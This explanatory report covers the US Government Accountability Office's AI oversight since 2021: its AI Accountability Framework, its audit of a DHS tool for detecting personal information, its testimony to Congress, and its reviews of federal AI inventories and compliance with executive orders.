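# The US Government Accountability Office's oversight of federal AI since 2021

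## What the GAO does and what its 2021 AI framework asks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit and investigation agency. It examines how the executive branch spends public money and whether federal programs work, and it publishes most of its reports. Congress created it in 1921. The President nominates and the Senate confirms its head, the Comptroller General, for a single 15-year term. Gene Dodaro held the post when GAO began overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), and the post has since become vacant. In June 2021 GAO published the AI Accountability Framework, a set of practices for agencies that use AI, with instructions for their auditors.

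### How a GAO audit runs

Congress can order GAO to do work, for example in a statute or committee report, and members of Congress can request it. The Comptroller General can also start work on his or her own authority. Under protocols last revised in 2017, GAO gives priority to orders from Congress, then to requests from congressional leaders and from the senior members of each party on a committee, then to requests from individual members. GAO keeps only a limited share of its resources for the Comptroller General's own projects, so Congress largely decides which federal uses of AI are audited.

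GAO also has a legal right to see agency records. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires each agency to give the Comptroller General the information he or she requests about its activities, organization and finances. If an agency stalls, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to answer, and can then report the matter to the President and Congress. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue, except over certain intelligence records and records that another statute shields from GAO. The President or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to agencies, can also block a suit by certifying that disclosing certain internal or law-enforcement records would substantially impair the government's operations. GAO's right to companies' records is narrower.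 The Comptroller General can subpoena a private party's record only if GAO already has access to it by law or agreement, which matters a good deal when an agency has bought its AI from a vendor.

An audit judges an agency against criteria, which can be a law, an OMB memorandum, the agency's own plan, or a recognized set of good practices. Auditors then gather evidence, which GAO (2019) sorts into physical evidence, documents, testimony and analysis. Analysis covers calculations and comparisons of data. A gap between the criteria and the evidence is a finding. Before drafting the report, GAO meets agency officials to confirm that its facts are current, correct and complete. The agency then generally gets 7 to 30 days to comment on the draft, and GAO expects the agency to take a single position. If the agency disagrees, GAO includes the disagreement and its own reply in the published report.

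A GAO report has practical effect mostly through its recommendations, which an agency may refuse. The law requires only that the agency tell Congress and GAO, within 180 days, what it has done or plans to do. GAO then checks for itself and tracks each recommendation in a public database, where it stays "open" until GAO closes it as implemented or not implemented. In a count of its recommendations to the Defense Department as of October 2008, GAO explained that it closes a recommendation as not implemented when the department does not intend to act on it or when events have made it moot. Of 2,726 recommendations from fiscal years 2001 to 2007, the department had implemented 62%, 28% were still open, and GAO had closed 10% as not implemented.

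Agencies carry out most of what GAO recommends. GAO (2024) reported making 1,200 or more recommendations a year, with over 75% typically implemented. GAO's *Recommendations* web page gives a similar share, measured over four years. That is slow for AI, given that ChatGPT had only just appeared four years before the end of 2026.

### How GAO made the framework

Auditors usually trace who approved a payment, on what form and under which rule, but AI may not leave records they can read. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which contains the framework, gives two reasons. The software's inner workings may be inherently hard to understand, or the vendor may keep them secret for commercial reasons. Experts GAO consulted said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly, even with full access to the software, the data and the trained networks. Vendors worry that an auditor with the source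 code could help someone copy the product, and training data may include private material such as patients' medical records. One expert noted that reviewing the code could take up to five years.

Many statements of AI principles already existed by then, including the nine principles in President Trump's December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government (EO 13960). But GAO found little guidance on how an outsider could test whether an agency was following them. GAO also needed such guidance for its own work. It was then starting investigations involving AI in national security, homeland security and justice, according to *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*, an article from the federal technology news outlet FedScoop.

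The work ran from February 2020 to June 2021 and centred on a forum that the Comptroller General convened on 9 and 10 September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organizations. They included federal and state auditors, academics, a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union, and staff of Google and IBM. GAO also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications, 58 found through a literature search and 10 recommended by experts. It compiled a list of practices from this material, counting a practice as "key" only if at least two independent sources described it as important for putting AI into use. Staff then checked each practice against GAO's existing standards for auditing and internal control and applied their professional judgment.

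The two-source rule is a weak test. Meeting it shows that informed people agreed on a practice, but GAO did not test whether agencies that follow the practice end up with better systems. The validation was also not fully independent. GAO sent the draft to the forum's participants and to its own internal reviewers for comment, so many of the people who checked the practices had helped supply them. This was probably as much as anyone could do in a first attempt in a young field, but it makes the framework a record of expert opinion in 2020 and 2021.

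### Four principles and 31 practices

GAO arranged the practices under four principles: governance (nine practices), data (eight), performance (nine) and monitoring (five).

Six of the governance practices concern the organization: its goals, roles, values, workforce, outside stakeholders and management of risk. Three concern the individual system: its technical specifications, its compliance with the law, and what the agency tells the public about it. Much of this would suit any large computer project. The audit procedure for Practice 1.1, "clear goals", is more demanding than its title suggests. The auditor is to determine whether the AI does the job more effectively, efficiently, economically, ethically and equitably than the conventional method, so the agency needs to have compared the two.

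Practice 1.6, on managing risk, is the most relevant to secretive vendors. GAO advises agencies that buy AI to require in the contract enough access to the data, the models and their parameters for an audit. Agencies should do this before signing, because GAO can subpoena a company only if it already has a right of access. There is a precedent in Canada, where the government retains the right to examine and test proprietary components of automated decision systems when a specific audit or investigation requires it.

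The forum's participants advised auditors to check that governance exists in practice as well as on paper. Auditors should ask for the oversight board's minutes, not just the chart that shows the board, to see whether it actually meets. They should also review appeals from people affected by the system. One participant's organization took five years to resolve disputes, and another's had a seven-year backlog.

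Five of the data practices cover the data used to build a model, and three cover the data it runs on. Practice 2.1 calls for a record of where the data came from and what has been done to them since. Under practice 2.3, the agency must explain how it separated the training data from the testing data. If the two overlap, the model is tested on cases it was trained on, so it scores well and then does worse on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. Other practices cover the choice of variables, synthetic or filled-in data, and privacy and security. For practice 2.2, on reliability, GAO took the definition from its general guidance to auditors. Reliable data are complete and accurate, and they are valid measures of the thing in question.

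The framework's best example concerns that last condition. US hospitals and insurers have used a predictive model to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The model gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input. But in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. The developers had used spending on health care as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same need, so the model scored them as lower risk and too few of them qualified for help.

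Some of the data practices would have missed the fault in this case. Spending records can be complete and accurate to the cent, and on practice 2.4 the agency could truthfully have answered that it had left race, a sensitive variable, out of the model. An auditor could catch the error by asking whether the data are a valid measure of what the agency cares about, because spending is not a valid measure of need. Practice 2.7, on bias in the data, and practice 3.8, on bias in the system's results, give the auditor two more chances to catch it. Comparing scores with actual illness across racial groups would have revealed the gap, but an auditor who checked how well the scores predicted spending might have found nothing wrong. Testing by race also requires someone to have recorded race. Forum participants said that some organizations prefer not to collect such data because they fear that knowing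 about a disparity would expose them to lawsuits.

Four of the performance practices apply to a system's components and five to the system as a whole. Three practices (documentation, metrics and assessment) appear at both levels in much the same words, so the framework's total of 31 practices slightly overstates the number of separate ideas. The repetition is useful because components that pass their own tests can still fail together. Practice 3.3 is the most demanding for auditors, who are expected to run test cases through the models themselves, check whether the results are reproducible, and measure accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). This requires access to the model and staff who know how to test it.

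Practice 3.9 covers human supervision. Following Singapore's government, GAO distinguishes among a human "in the loop", who makes each decision with the AI's advice, a human "on the loop", who watches and can take over, and a human "out of the loop", who cannot override the system. The higher the stakes for people's rights, the more supervision GAO expects. Its audit procedure includes collecting assessments of how work is divided between staff and the AI. This is sensible, because an official who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day is not really supervising the system.

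Monitoring has the fewest practices, and they address the risk that a model will go wrong even if no one changes it. How often an agency should check a model depends on how fast conditions change and how serious an error would be. A model that recognizes objects in pictures needs less monitoring than one that detects phishing emails, because the senders of those emails adapt. Under practice 4.4, the agency assesses whether a system is still useful and decides in advance on criteria for retiring it. A model trained on 2019 traffic might have been of little use in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced driving. Practice 4.5 calls for similar caution in expanding a system's use, because a model that works for one hospital's patients may do badly with another's.

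### From practice to audit procedure

Each practice comes with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor. Practice 4.2, for example, is to establish how much "drift" is acceptable. GAO distinguishes two kinds of drift, either of which can make a system perform worse. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data, and model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predictions.

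In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that are likely to contain an error, so that a caseworker can check them. In the training data, 20% of claims came in online, and when the agency launched the model, 60 of every 100 flagged claims did contain an error. The agency's monitoring plan requires the online share to stay between 10% and 30%, and at least 50 of every 100 flags to be correct. After six months the figures are 28% and 57, which are within the limits, but after a year they are 45% and 41, which are not. If the model flags 1,000 claims a month, the number of people who face a needless check each month has risen from 400 at launch to 590.

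The rise in online claims is data drift. The fall in correct flags might result from it or be a sign of model drift. Looking at paper claims alone is one way to find out. If those claims look the same as before but the model's flags on them have also become less accurate, then the link between a claim's features and its errors has changed, and adding more online claims to the training data will not be enough.

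Under the framework, auditors ask whether the agency has set an acceptable range for drift, whether it based that range on a risk assessment, whether the range suits the system's use, and how the agency can detect drift. To answer these questions, they collect the monitoring plan and any document that explains how the agency set its limits, review the plan and the statistical tests, and interview the developers, quality engineers and program managers.

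In the invented case, the agency easily passes the first question, but the second is harder. If someone picked 50 because it was a round number a little below 60, the auditor has a finding, and would have had one even in month six, when the model was working well. On the third question, the auditor would want to know who calculates these figures, how often, and what happened when they crossed the threshold. Practice 4.3 requires a record of the response.

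### The limits of the design

GAO acknowledges that the framework does not specify exact evaluation criteria or an acceptable level of performance, and says these depend on the use. A document meant for both route planning and cancer treatment could hardly do otherwise. But an agency that set its limit at 30 correct flags in 100 would also have "established" a range, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether it was good enough. Most of the procedures also consist of collecting documents, reviewing them and interviewing people. Unless the auditors also run the tests that practice 3.3 describes, a diligent agency with a poor model could look better than a careless one with a good model.

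The framework is also voluntary. GAO cannot order agencies to adopt it, but an agency has some reason to take it seriously once GAO uses it as audit criteria, as it later did. GAO also notes that not every practice applies to every system and that the framework has no specific criteria for assessing cybersecurity or privacy risks, even though agencies should assess both under practice 2.8.

The framework's age is a more serious problem. GAO wrote it for the machine learning of the time, and its literature search ended in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Many of the practices suit an agency that trains a model for one task, or pays someone else to, and can find out what went into it. But an agency whose staff use a general-purpose chatbot usually cannot document the sources of the training data (practice 2.1) or assess the choice of variables (2.4). It also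 cannot easily measure how far new data have drifted from training data it has never seen. Reproducible metrics (3.6) are harder to obtain when the same request can produce a different answer each time.

The counterargument is that general questions age better than technical rules. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* praises the framework as flexible enough to adapt to new technology and as a way for non-experts to ask the right questions. The journal belongs to the international organization of national audit offices, of which GAO is a member, so its praise is not independent. Still, the framework's basic questions apply to a chatbot as well as to a risk score: what the system is for, who answers for it, whether it is better than what came before, and how anyone would notice if it stopped working. On the whole, the governance and monitoring practices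 have lasted well and the data practices less so. Even the data questions remain useful, though, because an auditor learns something about the contract when an agency cannot say what its vendor's model was trained on.

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, published its own AI Risk Management Framework. Elham Tabassi, who led that work, had taken part in GAO's 2020 forum, and the two frameworks have much in common. Both are voluntary and let each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. They differ mainly in their intended readers. NIST wrote for organizations that want to manage the risks of their own AI, and it describes the outcomes they should reach under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means working out the context and possible harms before measuring anything, which GAO covers across several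 of its governance practices. NIST also says more about what makes a system trustworthy and about trade-offs such as that between privacy and accuracy, and in 2024 it added a companion document on generative AI. GAO wrote for the people who later check an organization's work, so each of its practices comes with documents to collect and people to interview. An agency could reasonably run its AI program on NIST's framework and use GAO's to prepare for audits.

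## How the framework was used in an audit and in testimony to Congress

GAO first audited an agency against the framework in a February 2024 report on AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Candice Wright, one of the two GAO directors responsible for the audit, described it to Federal News Network as a first attempt. GAO began the work in September 2022 on the Comptroller General's authority rather than at the request of Congress.

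### The tool GAO examined

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs a service called Automated Indicator Sharing. Companies, government bodies and foreign partners use it to exchange technical signs of cyberattacks in real time. Their submissions sometimes contain names, email addresses or Social Security numbers, which CISA is supposed to remove unless they relate directly to the threat. A tool called Automated PII Detection flags possible personally identifiable information (PII) in the text, and an analyst then decides what to remove.

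At first, staff checked every submission that might contain personal information, but there were soon too many. Since 2018 the tool has sent analysts only those with more than one type of personal information in a single field, so a field with only a name would not reach an analyst.

### Eleven practices as criteria

GAO chose 11 of the framework's 31 key practices. It wanted practices that covered all four principles, suited an agency in the early stages of adopting AI, and were highly relevant to this tool. It also drew on executive orders, federal guidance and the department's own 2020 AI strategy. One analyst rated each practice on a five-step scale, and another checked the reasoning.

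| Key practice | GAO's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly implemented | CISA measured accuracy but not speed, which was also a goal |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially | CISA's general project rules did not cover the tool or every office involved |
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA consulted other agencies, companies and civil liberties groups |
| Technical specifications | Fully | CISA documented them and tied them to the tool's goals |
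| Compliance with the law | Fully | DHS carried out the required privacy reviews |
| Data sources | Not implemented | CISA had no record of the data used in development |
| Data reliability | Not implemented | Officials knew of no assessment of the data |
| Component documentation | Mostly | CISA compared several products but did not document how it tuned the one it chose |
| System documentation | Minimally | CISA did not document how it tested the tool before deployment |
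| Human supervision | Fully | CISA had written procedures for the analysts' reviews |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | CISA's plan covered the sharing service but not the tool |

CISA had therefore fully implemented four practices, implemented five to some degree, and not implemented two. These grades are approximate, because an agency could earn "fully" by "largely" addressing the relevant questions, and the difference between "partially" (at least some questions) and "minimally" (at least one) is a matter of judgment.

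GAO's choice of practices also limited what it could find. It left out practice 3.3, under which auditors run test cases themselves, and both practices on bias, even though the tool would protect some people less if it recognized some kinds of names better than others. GAO based its top mark for human supervision on CISA's written procedures. It published no figure for how much personal information the tool misses.

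### From missing records to a recommendation

CISA's failure to meet practice 2.1, which calls for a record of the data's origins, shows how GAO gets from a practice to a recommendation. GAO asked CISA for that record and interviewed the officials in charge. They said the data may have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, but they could not confirm it. The people who had done the work were no longer available. CISA keeps records for three years, and the tool dates from 2015.

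Fabricated examples are a sensible way to avoid exposing real people, but a tool developed on them may do worse on real submissions, where personal details can appear in messier forms. Nobody can check this without the data. GAO concluded that CISA could not ensure that the tool's results were consistent and appropriate for detecting personal information, and recommended that CISA's director document the sources and origins of the data. DHS agreed but did not explain how CISA would recover information it had just said it no longer had. The more useful lesson is probably that other agencies need to make an exception for the records that document a system if they will run it for longer than they normally keep records.

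The reliability practice was not met because of the same gap. CISA officials considered the data adequate for their purpose but knew of no assessment to support this.

DHS objected to GAO's criticism of the tool's performance records. A senior official said the department had followed its normal acquisition process, which did not require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. This is a fair point, since the tool was built six years before the framework. GAO answered that CISA had changed the tool as recently as May 2022, and that the department's own strategy called for continual checks on AI already in use.

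### The inventory error and the department's reply

In 2022, DHS published an inventory of its AI uses under EO 13960. Two of the 21 entries were for cybersecurity, and GAO originally planned to examine both. One was the PII tool, and the other was Automated Scoring and Feedback, which attaches a confidence score to shared threat information. In July 2023, ten months into the audit, CISA staff told GAO that they had not built the scoring system as AI and did not consider it AI.

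The department's technology office, which compiled the inventory, disagreed. It said the system met the broad definition of AI in EO 13960, and DHS had described the system as a predictive model. GAO accepted CISA's view and called the inventory inaccurate. Whether the entry was an error depends on the definition of AI, but GAO's criticism of the process is hard to dispute. The technology office had cut 79 submissions to 21, removing sensitive uses and pure research, but it relied on the submitting agencies to determine what was AI. CISA staff did not understand how to have an entry removed, and the scoring system was still listed in November 2023.

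GAO made eight recommendations, one on checking the inventory and seven on the PII tool. DHS agreed with all of them and said it had already changed its inventory review in the fall of 2023. On its web page for the audit, GAO lists all eight as open and says it will provide an update once it confirms what DHS has done. The entries do not show whether DHS has acted.

### What GAO has told Congress

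On 16 May 2023, while the DHS audit was under way, Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, presented the framework to the Senate homeland security committee. In his written statement, he warned mainly of a severe shortage of digital expertise in the government, including in AI. One participant in a 2021 GAO discussion said their agency had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. Others said that federal pay was not competitive and that many candidates would not wait out the hiring process. One proposed remedy was a digital service academy, similar to the military academies. Ariga also argued that organizations that build or buy AI need to know in advance how auditors will evaluate it.

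Later testimony applied the framework to particular uses of AI. In *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas 2025), a statement to the Joint Economic Committee on 9 April 2025, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, discussed using AI to catch fraud, which GAO estimates costs the government $233 billion to $521 billion a year. He explained that a model would learn from past payments labeled as accurate, improper or fraudulent. If the labels are wrong, the model will miss fraud and hold up payments to people who are entitled to them, and staff could spend more time on its mistakes than it saves them. Thomas therefore stressed the framework's data practices and human review, and doubted whether government data were good enough. At a Senate budget hearing later that month, Comptroller General Dodaro also criticized federal work on AI data, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

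Thomas returned to the subject before a House subcommittee on 13 January 2026. The best example in *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026) is a tool that applied fixed rules and used no AI. On GAO's recommendation, the Small Business Administration had screened pandemic loans with it and identified $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible recipients or for unauthorized purposes. The framework's first practice is to check whether AI does a job better than the conventional method, and this conventional method would be hard to beat.

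The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been the subject of two hearings. On 15 September 2025, Carol Harris, a GAO director for information technology (IT), told a House subcommittee that VA had reported 40 AI use cases in 2023 and 229 in 2024 (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). Harris also counted 27 recommendations that VA had not implemented. Only one, on its AI inventory, was about AI. The other 26 concerned VA's general IT management, so they were evidence about its capacity to run AI projects rather than about any AI system.

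By the next hearing, on 13 July 2026, VA had corrected the inventory, which had grown to 367 use cases. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026) discussed the department's plans to use generative AI on disability claims, including for preliminary decisions. Thomas warned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how they produce an answer. This makes errors harder to detect and could complicate a veteran's appeal. VA had also not fully implemented 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on the disability program since 2021.

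Thomas described another VA model, which is used to detect thieves who redirect veterans' payments to their own bank accounts. According to VA, one or two of every 1,000 changes to direct deposit details are fraudulent. Thomas gave no error rates for the model, though they matter a great deal when fraud is this rare. Suppose the model catches 90% of fraudulent changes and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 100,000 changes are fraudulent, it will flag 90 fraudulent changes and 999 honest ones, so about 11 of every 12 flags will be wrong. Investigators review the flagged changes, but they can do so properly only if there are enough staff for that workload.

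At both hearings, GAO's witnesses said that VA could use the framework. Neither witness reported that GAO had rated a VA system against it. The list of current work attached to GAO's July statement includes an update of the framework.

### GAO's rules for its own AI

GAO also uses AI in its own work. In April 2026, Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, told senators that GAO's proposed budget would increase its internal use of emerging technology, MeriTalk reported. In August, GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) set out how the agency would manage this use and committed it to "the same high standards" as the agencies it audits.

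Much of the plan follows the framework. A council reviews each proposed use, GAO pilots broad uses before full deployment, and staff must review AI-generated material before using it in an audit. GAO also publishes an inventory of its AI uses. On a scale of foundational, developing and advanced, it rated its own progress as developing in four areas and foundational in a fifth, data.

GAO had not yet written rules for documenting the sources of the data behind its own AI, more than two years after it faulted CISA for lacking such a record. It also had no process for tracking the costs and benefits of each use of AI, and planned to develop measures of progress before the 2027 edition of the strategy. GAO promised standard contract language to protect its own data but did not mention access to vendors' models and data, which the framework advises agencies to obtain.

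The comparison is inexact because CISA's tool had been running for years, while GAO published its first AI use case only in early 2024. Some of GAO's individual tools may also be better documented than its general rules suggest. GAO deserves credit for publishing a low rating for itself, but it chose its own ratings and did not provide the evidence it would expect from an agency.

GAO plans to monitor the government's use of AI and recruit AI experts under its 2027 to 2032 strategic plan, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026).

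### What an audit of one system can find

An auditor who read only policies and inventories would have missed much of what GAO found at CISA. GAO identified the doubtful inventory entry after a series of interviews and document requests about that one system. CISA also gave GAO five test reports, which might have met a checklist requirement. Three were about the wider sharing service, and one tested the function that analysts use for their reviews. The only report on the PII tool's own performance described tests CISA ran after deploying the 2018 version.

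But GAO did not run the tool, so it could report that CISA lacked evidence that the tool worked well, but not whether it did. In a review published in April 2026, VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, directly checked automated decisions on death benefits. Thomas told Congress that the review found legal or procedural problems in almost all of them.

GAO has rarely examined a single federal AI system this closely in public. The nearest cases concern the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In a 2024 audit, GAO used the framework's documentation practices to assess models that help choose a research sample of tax returns, FedScoop reported. The IRS agreed to finish documenting those models, including which alternatives it had considered, according to MeriTalk. GAO also looked at how the IRS selects returns for audit and warned that parts of the automated process could skew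 selection toward people with certain demographic characteristics, according to FedScoop. GAO's broader 2026 review of the IRS's use of AI relied instead on inventories, management documents and interviews.

The list attached to Thomas's July 2026 statement has 38 published works on AI and related topics. It does not include the DHS audit, and none of the titles names an individual AI system. GAO can test AI directly when it has access. In November 2026 it released results from covert tests of popular AI platforms, but those were publicly available commercial products, not agency systems.

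Such audits are scarce, probably in part because they take so long. The DHS audit took 17 months and covered one component of one service. Meanwhile, the department's public inventory grew from 21 AI uses to 50.

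## Auditing AI inventories and compliance with two executive orders

GAO can examine a federal AI system only if it knows the system exists. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, requires agencies to list their uses of AI. Much of GAO's government-wide work on AI has been checking those lists and whether agencies comply with related rules.

### What the order and the law require

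EO 13960 set nine principles. Agencies should use AI only within the law and where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. Their systems should be accurate, hold up against attack, and make sense to the people who use them. Agencies should also define who is responsible for each system, test it regularly, tell the public about it, and enforce safeguards on its use.

Principles this broad are hard to audit, but the order also gave agencies concrete duties. Every year, each agency must compile an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, excluding classified or sensitive uses and research and development. It must share the inventory with other agencies, publish what it can, and name a responsible official. Agencies also had to review their existing AI and make a plan to fix or retire any system inconsistent with the order.

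A council of agencies' chief information officers issued instructions for the inventories in October 2021. For each use of AI, an agency had to give a name, the responsible office, a contact, a summary, and the stage of development, and say whether to withhold the entry from the public.

In December 2022 Congress put the inventories into law through the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defense authorization act, so a president could no longer end the requirement just by canceling an executive order. President Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI (EO 14110) expanded what agencies had to report, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security still had to publish an inventory under EO 13960 and the statutes.

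### The December 2023 audit

From April 2022 to December 2023, GAO audited the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 major civilian agencies. It left out the Defense Department, which it had recently covered in separate reports. For each agency, GAO examined the inventory sent to OMB and the public version. It compared the entries with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for missing data, duplicates and other obvious errors, and asked officials to explain what it found.

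Twenty agencies reported 1,241 use cases, meaning specific tasks or problems for which they used or planned to use AI. The other three said they had none. NASA (390) and the Commerce Department (285) accounted for more than half. NASA reported using AI to help planetary rovers select specimens, and Commerce used it to count seabirds in drone photographs. Agencies made 888 of the use cases public.

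Agencies listed about 200 of the use cases as in operation and almost half as only planned. They gave no stage for 346 entries, and for another 151 they wrote in an answer that was not on the official list. So 40% of the entries had no valid answer about whether the agency was using the AI yet, and the true number in operation may well have been higher than 200.

Only five of the 20 agencies gave complete information for every entry: the Education and Justice Departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Social Security Administration. Thirteen agencies left out required items. Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects that did not belong in the inventories, more than a fifth of all entries. Four agencies listed some uses twice. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. DHS had also listed uses that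 were not AI, and GAO returned to this problem in its cybersecurity audit two months later.

Unclear or inconsistent instructions partly caused some of these errors. VA had entered "FDA approved" as the stage of some medical systems because none of the four permitted answers fit and there was no "other" option. VA also pointed out that the instructions allowed research projects that led to a product for the agency, although EO 13960 excluded research. GAO accepted this and removed VA from its list of agencies that had wrongly included research.

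A more important limit of GAO's method was that it could not find systems an agency had failed to list. GAO compared entries with the instructions, which could reveal blank fields and entries that did not belong. An agency could therefore get a clean result with a short and badly incomplete inventory.

GAO also checked whether agencies had met 18 requirements from two executive orders (EO 13960 and one from 2019), a 2020 statute and an OMB memorandum. Ten of the 23 agencies met all the requirements that applied to them. Two of the ten, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, had no AI to report and so had little to do. Five others passed despite faulty inventories, because GAO gave credit for preparing an inventory regardless of its quality. Only the remaining three, the Department of Justice, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security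 Administration, had complete inventories.

Agencies did worst on planning how to fix or retire AI that violated the principles. This is arguably the most important duty in the order, since it could lead an agency to switch a system off. Of the 20 agencies with AI, eight had no such plan and two had incomplete ones. The Commerce and Interior Departments had concluded that all their AI already complied. GAO assessed only the plans and did not report how many systems agencies had fixed or retired.

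OMB was also late in issuing guidance on buying and using AI, which the AI in Government Act of 2020 required by September 2021. In November 2023 OMB had only a draft, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow from the guidance.

### The 35 recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Sorting GAO's public list by subject shows where the early progress was.

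| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Implemented by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to fix or retire AI that breaks the principles | 10 | 0 |
| Review powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Carry out government-wide duties (OMB, OSTP and OPM) | 6 | 3 |

Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part, and four took no position. NASA, which agreed in part, said it relied on its AI practitioners to report faithfully and that some information might not be available. The remaining two agencies, OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), each rejected a recommendation.

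OMB objected to GAO's recommendation that it publish a "roadmap" of its planned AI guidance, because EO 14110 already listed what OMB had to do and by when. President Biden signed the order after GAO sent out its draft report. GAO agreed that the order met the recommendation and later closed it as implemented.

The dispute with OSTP was about the 2019 order, which gave extra duties to "implementing agencies". OSTP said it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies but had no record of telling them. One agency told GAO it was "likely" on the list, and two said they did not know whether they were. GAO recommended that OSTP tell agencies which of them had to review their powers to regulate AI. OSTP replied that the implementing agencies were the members of a White House committee on AI, that members knew they belonged to it, and that the order did not require any announcement.

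OSTP was right that the order did not require an announcement, as GAO conceded. GAO's advice was still sensible, since an agency is unlikely to carry out a duty it does not know it has. But better communication probably would not have changed much. Four agencies had failed to produce the required regulatory plan, and none gave uncertainty about its status as the reason. Interior, for example, cited a lack of resources, and Transportation said other agencies were still reviewing its plan.

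By August 2024 OMB, OPM and the Transportation Department had together implemented four recommendations, and the total was still four in July 2025. None of the four involved correcting an AI inventory. Progress was slow partly because the requirements kept changing. The 2023 instructions added items, including dates, information about the developer, and whether the use was consistent with EO 13960. When Transportation gave GAO an updated inventory in May 2024, GAO did not accept it because the department had used an earlier year's instructions. Other agencies did not provide evidence of their changes. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy.

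At least two inventories have improved since then. VA had corrected its inventory by July 2026. DHS sent GAO a revised inventory in March 2024 that still had gaps, but in February 2026 GAO found that the department's new inventory, published that January, contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

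### What a complete inventory can leave out

FedScoop reported that the January inventory listed more than 200 uses of AI. Critics say the public still learns little from it about the tools DHS uses to enforce immigration law. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and its Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE) have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they say the entries lack the detail the public needs to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

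The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE uses to identify people, shows how this can be compatible with GAO's finding. The app sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS. In its June 2026 update, DHS classed the app as high-impact, OMB's category for AI that can seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services and so needs extra safeguards. DHS answered the inventory's question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." That completes the field, but DHS gave no monitoring results or performance figures. ICE also said that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. An error rate would be more useful than any of these answers, because a false match could lead officers to detain the wrong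 person.

DHS decided that another tool, ELITE, was not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that tools of its kind are. ELITE uses generative AI from the software company Palantir to extract addresses from records such as warrants, which helps officers find people to arrest or deport. Under the rules, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. DHS says that officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

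Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defense a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but was writing in a personal capacity. Human review is relevant under OMB's definition, since an officer who investigates independently may have their own good reasons to act. But an officer who only glances at an address before driving to it is relying mainly on the tool. To determine which is typical, an auditor would need to know how often officers reject ELITE's leads and how long they spend on each.

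The same problem affects other entries. In July 2026, FedScoop reported on changes in the updated inventory and quoted an observer who said DHS had not consistently given written reasons for removing the high-impact label. The observer was more positive about a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, the only use that DHS moved up to high-impact, and said the inventory had become "more honest" there.

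In February 2025 the DHS inspector general reported that the department had initially left 66 use cases out of its public inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department had listed them internally but had not formally justified leaving them out. Lawfare reported that records advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses, so the difference does not prove that ICE broke the rules. But GAO's method could not detect omissions like these, which are more worrying than missing contact details.

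### Thirteen requirements from EO 14110

In September 2024 GAO reported on how well agencies were carrying out EO 14110. The order contained more than 100 requirements. GAO selected those that were due within 150 days, affected the management of AI or the hiring of AI staff across the government, and had clear deliverables. That left 13, which GAO assigned to six groups of offices:

- The Executive Office of the President had to set up a White House AI council and a task force on AI hiring.
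- OMB had to convene a council of agencies' chief AI officers, issue guidance on using AI, and issue instructions for the inventories.
- OSTP and OMB had to identify where the government most needed AI staff and how to hire them faster.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) had to publish a framework for approving new cloud technologies, and a board it supports had to consider giving priority to AI projects.
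- OPM had to review hiring rules, consider allowing temporary appointments outside the usual process, coordinate hiring across agencies, and issue guidance on pay.
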